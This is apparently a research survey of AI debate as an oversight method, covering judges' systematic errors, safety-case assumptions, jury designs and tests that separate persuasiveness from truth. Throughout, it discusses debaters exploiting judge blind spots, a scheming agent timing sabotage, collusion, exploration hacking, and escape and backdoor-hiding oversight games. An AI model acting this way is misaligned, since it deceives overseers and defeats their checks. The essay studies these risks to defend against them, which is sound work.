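A proposer can only learn to exploit a judge's errors if they follow a pattern. Suppose a judge answers 10,000 simple questions and gets 1% of them wrong. If her errors are random, she has a 1% chance of getting any given question wrong, and she would get a different set wrong if she answered them again. If her errors are systematic, she gets the same 100 wrong every time.

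Training averages out a judge's random errors. If she errs at random 1% of the time, a lie wins 1% of the time whichever question it leads to, so over thousands of debates it gets far less reward than the truth. Asking her three times and taking the majority answer would also cut her error rate to about 0.03%. Neither method helps with systematic errors, because a lie that leads to one of the 100 questions she always gets wrong wins every time, and training reinforces it.

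### Steering the debate

When debaters narrow a dispute to one small claim, they also choose which question the judge answers. Suppose the judge trusts medical tests too much. One person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and the test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones and one sick one test positive, so a positive result means roughly a 2% chance of disease, but the judge thinks it means 95%.

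A judge might seldom encounter, by chance, a question that she systematically gets wrong. But Alice, who is defending a false claim about a screening programme, can build her case so that its only false step depends on such a question. Bob finds that step and challenges it, as he should, but the judge sides with Alice.

A judge who is wrong about 1% of questions could be wrong in nearly every debate in which Alice wants to deceive her, because Alice needs only one argument that works. If Alice can choose among 500 arguments, each ending in a different question, and the judge's errors are spread evenly, there is a 99% chance that at least one argument ends in a question the judge gets wrong (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

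### What the safety case assumes about people

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), depends on the judge being reliable. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, the system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, and the developer has to show that the agent won't sabotage the work.

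The sketch compares debate with a computation too large to run, which would write out every argument and counterargument and ask simulated human judges about every branch. Debate is supposed to reach the same result by following a single branch. Matching that result is useful only if the full computation gives true answers. If people systematically misread medical tests, its answers will contain the same error, and so will those of a debate that matches it perfectly. In an online comment, Irving, a co-author of the sketch, called this "a big issue".

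The sketch therefore assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions judges face. This requires limits on both people's systematic errors and the errors of the AI model that imitates those people during training. The limit on the model's errors could fail if the model deliberately misrepresents human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

AISI's researchers suggest using trial debates to measure human judges' errors, but they see problems with this. In mathematics, they could compare verdicts with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly. Where there are no known answers, they could look for biases they already know about but would miss others.

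The sketch also leaves open how low the error rate has to be. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before its next round of training and needs 20 bad ones to succeed at sabotage. If the judges' errors let 1% of its actions be bad, it can take about 10, which isn't enough, but at 3% it can take about 30, which is. The sketch assumes that every mistake does as much harm as possible, since a scheming agent could save its harmful actions for the cases that judges get wrong.

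The researchers expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They chose AI research partly because they think moral and emotional biases matter less there, but ordinary reasoning errors remain. One of the remedies they suggest is to let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) models the human judge as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer, because people don't always answer the same question in the same way. He assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution μ, but nobody has to know which ones.

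Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may pick a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ and replace the judge's answer to any of them with his own. If Alice is lying, Bob can pick questions that the judge gets wrong, such as those about tests for rare diseases, and correct the answers. If Alice is telling the truth, Bob can use the same power to overrule correct answers. Alice therefore wins only if she has an argument that convinces the judge no matter which set Bob picks.

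The set would usually be too large to write down, so Irving borrows the idea of copying a debater from cross-examination:

1. The debaters receive the question.
2. The developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff. They can ask Cliff whether he rejects the judge's answer to any particular question, and they reset him each time so that he can't adapt to earlier questions.
3. They test Cliff on questions drawn at random from μ to check that he doesn't reject more than a share ε.
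4. Alice and Bob debate, both knowing what Cliff would reject. If the debate reaches a question that Cliff rejects, Bob decides the answer.

The copy keeps Bob from rejecting a question just because he is about to lose on it. But this means Cliff has to work out his objections before the debate begins, which could be very hard. Irving considered building Cliff up gradually during the debate but didn't see how to do it, because different lines of argument can lead to the same question and Bob's allowance would be hard to divide between them.

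The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters could only reject sets that they can describe efficiently. "Tests for rare diseases" is such a description, but a judge's errors may be scattered across subjects with nothing obvious in common. Irving thought something useful could still be proved for limited debaters, though he wasn't confident. A later forum proposal, *Can we trust the judge?*, would have a third AI system, instead of a debater, flag claims that exploit human biases.

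### Which questions to count

The error limit means little until somebody specifies μ, the distribution of questions it applies to. μ could represent the questions people normally face or the ones that trained debaters put to the judge, and Irving stresses that these may be very different. For example, questions about tests for rare diseases might make up 1% of the questions people normally face but most of the ones debaters choose, so a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make debate safe.

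The choice of μ also affects how much Bob can reject. If μ consists of ordinary questions, a 1% allowance might let him reject almost everything that comes up in debates, and Alice could hardly prove anything. If μ consists of the questions in debates, he can reject far fewer of them, but the judge has to be right on 99% of the questions that debaters have learned to ask her. Developers can at least find out what those questions are by watching the debaters, whereas they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions.

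In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked how anyone could verify ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that in some cases developers can get better answers by paying for more expertise and time, then compare the judge's answers with those. This requires knowing μ, which he said is hard. If a team of experts checked 300 random questions and found no mistakes, the developers could be about 95% confident that the judge's error rate was below 1%, but they would miss any mistake that the experts also make.

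Irving also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that developers can guard against while the system remains useful, but the judge's real error rate could be higher.

Wei Dai also doubted that many true claims would survive Bob's rejections. He imagined a judge who can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and a debate about one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob could reject every relevant one. Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without the judge's help. The example assumes that Bob picks his set after seeing the question under debate, as he does in Irving's protocol, where developers copy him at that point. Irving's reply didn't address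 the example.

The same would happen in a debate about a single screening programme if everything relevant to it made up less than 1% of μ. Bob couldn't use this to establish a false claim, since the rule only helps him refute Alice, but the protocol would reject many true claims. Developers could avoid this by measuring the 1% within each topic, but they would then have to assume that the judge is right 99% of the time on every topic.

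Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that people's errors are more complicated than this. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and many of those mistakes are close to random, but manipulation, such as flattery, produces errors in a predictable direction. Irving's model has difficulty representing these effects because H depends only on the question. A judge who answers a question correctly in a calm test may get it wrong after an hour of flattery from a debater.

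### Arguments that survive a few wrong answers

Debate rules can also discourage Alice from resting her whole case on one answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule, mainly to deal with obfuscated arguments. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob then either picks one of them to debate further or wins by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them.

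They give the example of a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says 66 support her conclusion. If it is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has about a 26% chance of exposing her by checking one of them at random, and a 95% chance over ten tries. If Alice had said only 50 papers support her conclusion, a single false one could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rule lets him win by pointing out how fragile her argument is.

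This would make it harder to exploit a judge with a narrow blind spot. To avoid exposure, Alice would need the judge to be wrong about all 17 papers instead of one. But if the judge always trusts studies with very small samples, all 17 could be studies of that kind.

Li and colleagues don't try to correct such mistakes. Like earlier theoretical work on debate, including the prover-estimator protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, their work treats human judgment as a black box that the debaters can consult. They prove that no protocol of this kind can find a flawed step with substantially fewer questions to the judge. To do better, researchers would have to assume something about how people make judgments. The result concerns the number of questions the judge must answer, not bias, but it gives a second reason to study the patterns in people's answers that Dearnaley wanted to model.

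### When a jury helps

A developer can also use several judges whose blind spots differ. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist on AISI's alignment team, argues in his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer a single judge towards her blind spots, and he proposes juries as a partial remedy. Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop the argument in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (June 2026), which Carro and colleagues describe as an urgent call for solutions.

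The mathematics of juries goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. In his theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, jurors choose between two answers by majority vote. If they are competent and their errors are independent, a larger jury is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. Competence here means being right more than half the time. If jurors are right less than half the time, the same arithmetic works against them:

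| Independent jurors | Majority is right if each juror is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each juror is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voudouris warns that juries can amplify shared biases. Jurors who are right 60% of the time on average may be right only 40% of the time on certain questions, and a debater who can steer towards those questions is more likely to mislead a majority of 101 jurors than a single juror.

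Juries work much better when jurors have different blind spots. Suppose three jurors each always get 1% of questions wrong, and their blind spots overlap only by chance. At least two of them are wrong on about 3 questions in 10,000, compared with 100 for a single judge. If Alice again has 500 arguments to choose from, her chance of finding one that fools the majority falls from 99% to about 14%. With five jurors, it is about 0.5%.

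Moderate overlap removes most of this benefit. If all the jurors share half their blind spots, the majority is wrong on at least 50 questions in 10,000 however large the jury is, and Alice's chance is at least 92%. A jury of copies of one AI model has the same problem. In the panels Carro and colleagues studied, larger juries of this kind didn't help when most jurors had the same false belief.

Some ways of improving individual jurors might also make their errors more alike. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists like those used in courtrooms, which have made different judges' decisions more consistent. A checklist would help against random errors, but if it leaves out something important, every juror may overlook it.

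UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists discussion among judges as an open question, along with pooling their answers and giving more weight to confident ones. Weighting answers by confidence helps if judges are less sure when they are wrong, but a debater could look for questions on which judges are both wrong and certain.

Carro and colleagues found some benefit from weighting votes by confidence, but they acknowledge that their results concern average cases, because their debaters argued for assigned statements and couldn't search for the jury's weaknesses. Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case crucial, because a debater can steer towards any claim that most of the jury gets wrong.

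## Tests that separate persuasiveness from truth

Debaters' win rate can rise because they are getting closer to the truth or because they are getting better at exploiting the judge. Six kinds of test can help developers distinguish between the two. Four require questions whose answers the researchers know but keep from the debaters and the judge. The other two, the planted-rhetoric and second-judge tests, can be run without known answers.

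| Test | A pass | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| One debater defends both answers in turn | It wins clearly more often with true answers, and this advantage lasts through training | The advantage shrinks, even if the win rate rises |
| Judge accuracy plotted against persuasiveness over a long training run | Accuracy rises or holds as the debaters get more persuasive | Accuracy falls while persuasiveness keeps rising |
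| Debaters trained to win with falsehoods | They keep losing to an honest opponent that trains as long as they do | They learn to win |
| Rhetoric planted on one side | Verdicts barely move | Verdicts shift towards the rhetoric |
| A second judge that the debaters never trained against | Both judges' approval rises together | Only the training judge's approval rises |
| Proposer accuracy on questions with withheld answers | It rises and stays near its peak | It falls while the proposer's reward rises |

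### Defending both answers

Researchers give a model the true answer to a question to argue for and record how strongly the judge believes it, then do the same with a false answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) calculates a score by subtracting the logarithm of the judge's belief in the false answer from the logarithm of its belief in the true one. If the judge gives 80% to the true answer in the first case and 60% to the false answer in the second, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

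They prefer this score over the judge's accuracy, and give the example of a judge who believes whatever the model chooses to say. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be very accurate while providing no oversight. Her two-sided score would be zero, because she would believe the false answers just as readily.

The same thing could happen gradually. In an invented example, a proposer chooses its own answers, and 80% of them are true throughout training. At three points, researchers also make it defend assigned true and false answers, and the judge treats these like the answers the proposer chose.

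| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| False answers accepted | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Proposer's win rate | 65% | 73% | 81% |
| Judge accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Truth advantage (percentage points) | 50 | 35 | 20 |

Judge accuracy stays flat because true answers are four times as common as false ones, so accepting 5 points more of the true answers makes up for accepting 20 points more of the false ones. The proposer's incentive to be right has fallen by 60%, but a developer who saw only the win rate and judge accuracy might conclude that the proposer had become more convincing with no downside. If the trend continued, the incentive would disappear once the judge accepted about 92% of true and false answers alike, and her accuracy would still be 75%.

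The test adds nothing when two copies of a model argue assigned sides at the same time, because it then measures only judge accuracy. It can also mislead because it depends on a model lying well when told to, which models trained to be honest may not do.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They tried the test on 100 school mathematics problems, giving a calculator to some of the debaters but not to the judge. Debate gave the largest truth advantage of the methods they compared, and the advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. Consultancy did worse than rewarding a model for agreeing with what the judge already thought. But they did not train the debaters, and the problems were easy.

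### Following a long training run

A model's win rate against itself stays level during training, so researchers have to measure its persuasiveness against other opponents. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* uses versions of the model from other stages of training. Judge accuracy also changes with the share of answers that are true, so researchers should separately track how often judges accept true answers and how often they accept false ones, or use a correlation measure, as Google DeepMind did.

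The main risk is stopping training too early. In the mathematics debates where the critic learned to bluff, judge accuracy fell sharply only after the first 50 training steps, so a 40-step run would not have shown the drop.

Best-of-N sampling can preview the effects of training with little compute. Arcadia Alignment plotted proposer accuracy against win rate as the number of samples rose from 1 to 20, and describes good results in such a test as "necessary but not sufficient" for success in training. On the programming problems, accuracy fell when there was no critic, which shows that the selection was strong enough to expose the judge's weaknesses. If accuracy had risen both with and without a critic, the team couldn't have told whether the critic was protecting the judge or the selection was too weak to exploit those weaknesses. Even with a critic, some of the curves were starting to bend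 downwards at the strongest selection.

### Training debaters to lie

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that experiments should test whether the winning strategy is honest. If debaters are picked at random, honest ones might win only because nobody has practised lying, so researchers should train the debaters before testing the judge.

The most direct test gives one debater only false answers, rewards it for winning, and trains an honest opponent alongside it. The opponent has to keep learning, or the liar may win by exploiting that opponent's particular weaknesses. If the liar wins, that is strong evidence that the training rewards persuasiveness over truth, because the test has produced actual lies that beat both the opponent and the judge. A loss is weaker evidence that the training favors truth, since a longer run or a more capable liar might have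 succeeded. Kenton and colleagues ran a milder test when they told debaters to mislead, because those debaters had not been trained to lie.

A model could also hold back during training through exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that the rewards can't reinforce them. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, says that a developer has to support two separate claims, that debaters are honest whenever the game is in equilibrium and that training has reached an equilibrium. Proofs can support the first claim, but the second needs evidence from the trained model. A flat reward curve isn't enough, because it could also mean that the model has stopped exploring. Pfau suggests making small changes to the model's weights to see whether its performance holds up, and searching its internals for nearby inputs on which it behaves badly. He says researchers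 are still far from being able to rule out exploration hacking.

### Planted rhetoric and second judges

To pass a planted-rhetoric test, a protocol needs a shift close to zero and enough judges to confirm it. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues had 369 judges and could only place the shift between about 3 and 14 percentage points. Narrowing that range to 2 points either side of the estimate would take about 3,000 judges, because halving the uncertainty requires four times as many.

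Researchers also have to guess which rhetoric to plant. They could instead copy it from debaters trained to win, and let the other side respond. A shift in the judge's verdicts would reveal rhetoric that training could exploit, though the protocol might still work, since rhetoric available to both sides may cancel out.

Using a second judge takes less work, because it can score existing transcripts. But two judges may share a weakness, as the experiments with reasoning judges showed. Disagreement between them can also mislead, because a second judge that follows the arguments less well than the first may miss a real improvement.

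The second judge also becomes less independent once developers act on its verdicts. Suppose they save 20 versions of a debater and release the one it scores highest. That is best-of-20 selection against the second judge, so they would need a third judge to check the result.

### Withholding the answers

In this test, as in the Google DeepMind runs, researchers use the answer key only to measure the proposer's progress. The test is the most direct of the six, but it can miss bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to debate, so researchers need comparison runs with no critic and with random rewards. Questions with answer keys may also differ from the ones that matter. Elasky and colleagues' comparison of critic and judge is a useful check before training, but they warn that their results on programs and puzzles are not evidence that debate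 will work in fuzzier domains.

### When the debaters are much more capable than the judge

A protocol that passes with a slightly weaker judge may fail with a much weaker one, so researchers should repeat the tests at several gaps in ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how fast oversight gets worse as the gap grows. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side supervises and the other tries to escape supervision.

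In the debate game, with the judge as supervisor, two debaters argued assigned sides for three rounds on 20 questions from each of four datasets. More capable judges did better on three of the datasets, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. The result for debaters offers limited reassurance, because both sides of a debate improve together and their gains can cancel out.

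The researchers then estimated how well a chain of supervisors would work, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every link has to hold. If two links each hold 72% of the time, for example, the chain succeeds about 52% of the time. For a total gap of 400 rating points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time, the estimates with the best number of links were:

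| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| A simulated escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but it is only 1.7 points above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. As the gap widens further, the estimate for debate approaches 50%.

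These figures are extrapolations, because the models' ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377 and no pair was 400 points apart. The ratings also reflect what people like, which may include persuasiveness. The debaters were told to argue for false answers but not trained to do so. Engels and colleagues make a stronger case for their way of measuring the problem than for their estimate of its size.

### Experts as a hidden standard

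Researchers usually study questions without an answer key by substituting questions that experts can answer and the judge can't. They hide the experts' answer from the judge and count how often the judge's verdict after the debate matches it. This method is often called sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between the judge's and the experts'. In the debates about stories, an expert is anyone who has read the story, and *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the aim as getting expert-level performance from a judge who hasn't read it.

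*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from about late 2023, points out that if a debate about a story goes on long enough, the debaters will have quoted the whole text, and the judge can ignore their arguments and read it. The talk proposes using GPQA instead, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists in the right subfield can answer them, but scientists from other fields do poorly even after searching the internet for half an hour or more. At the time, models were too weak to debate such questions (GPT-4 with a search tool got only 39% right), but that is no longer the obstacle.

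The talk also sets a stricter standard than average accuracy. A judge should stay at 50–50 unless one side has fully made its case, so the relevant measure is how often she is confident and wrong. In the New York University debates, this happened on 6 or 7% of questions, after months of practice. However, Carro and colleagues found that people's most confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable than the rest. They also recorded each judge's opinion beforehand, which keeps researchers from crediting a protocol for what the judge already believed.

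Experts are an imperfect standard. If they are right 90% of the time, a judge who is always right will agree with them only 90% of the time, while a judge who makes exactly the same mistakes will always agree with them. Experts also agree most on settled questions, where debate is least needed. And once AI systems know more than any expert, no group of people can supply the hidden answer.

### The experiments Irving and Askell proposed

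In 2019, AI systems couldn't yet hold a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in every role. They wanted questions with a known true answer and a plausible false one. The debaters should know more about the question than the judge, but the judge should be able to check some facts. The full argument for the true answer had to be too long to fit into the debate, and the debaters' behaviour shouldn't reveal which of them was lying.

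Human liars can give themselves away in ways that AI liars might not, which is a serious problem for testing debate on people. In the game about a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge can give each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. The honest player wins because people find it hard to invent details that fast. An AI liar might not find it hard, so the honest player's win wouldn't show that the protocol works for AI.

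They also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, the layperson who attended sided with the liar because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed. In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve certain logic problems, they let a judge ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest expert. The question has no proven answer, so the answer both experts believed counted as correct. Two informal debates can't establish much, and experts used to explaining the truth may be poor liars.

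Another test they suggest requires knowing only part of the right answer. In an earlier experiment, economists sent employers about 5,000 résumés, giving otherwise identical applicants names that sounded white or African American, and the names affected who got a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could therefore test whether debate makes judges less sensitive to the name. A judge could pass this test and still choose the wrong applicants, as long as she would have chosen the same ones under different names.

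Irving and Askell expected comparisons between protocols to carry over to advanced AI better than absolute accuracy figures, and they trusted a negative result more than a positive one. They wrote that if people turn out to be bad judges of some kind of question, developers can stop AI systems from claiming to answer it.

### Questions that UK AISI is funding

UK AISI's Alignment Project now supports research on similar questions. One is whether giving judges more time improves their verdicts enough to make up for having fewer verdicts. Another is whether AI systems show signs of trustworthiness, perhaps in their internal workings, since people can sometimes tell from tone or crispness whether an expert is trustworthy without understanding the subject. Debate training might destroy such signs, because a debater could learn to imitate a trustworthy tone.

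The institute also wants people to try protocols that are still mainly theoretical. It suggests repeating the OpenAI team's experiments with cross-examination, which later human studies left out, and having people play both roles in prover-estimator debate. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, tests prover-estimator debate with trained language models on checkable tasks and reports misaligned incentives, even though the rewards were designed to match the theory.

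Another proposed test is to make small changes to what people see during a debate and measure how much the outcome changes. Researchers can do this without knowing the right answer. Prover-estimator debate depends on arguments that survive such changes. Stable verdicts could still be wrong, but verdicts that are often reversed by trivial changes are a poor basis for rewards.
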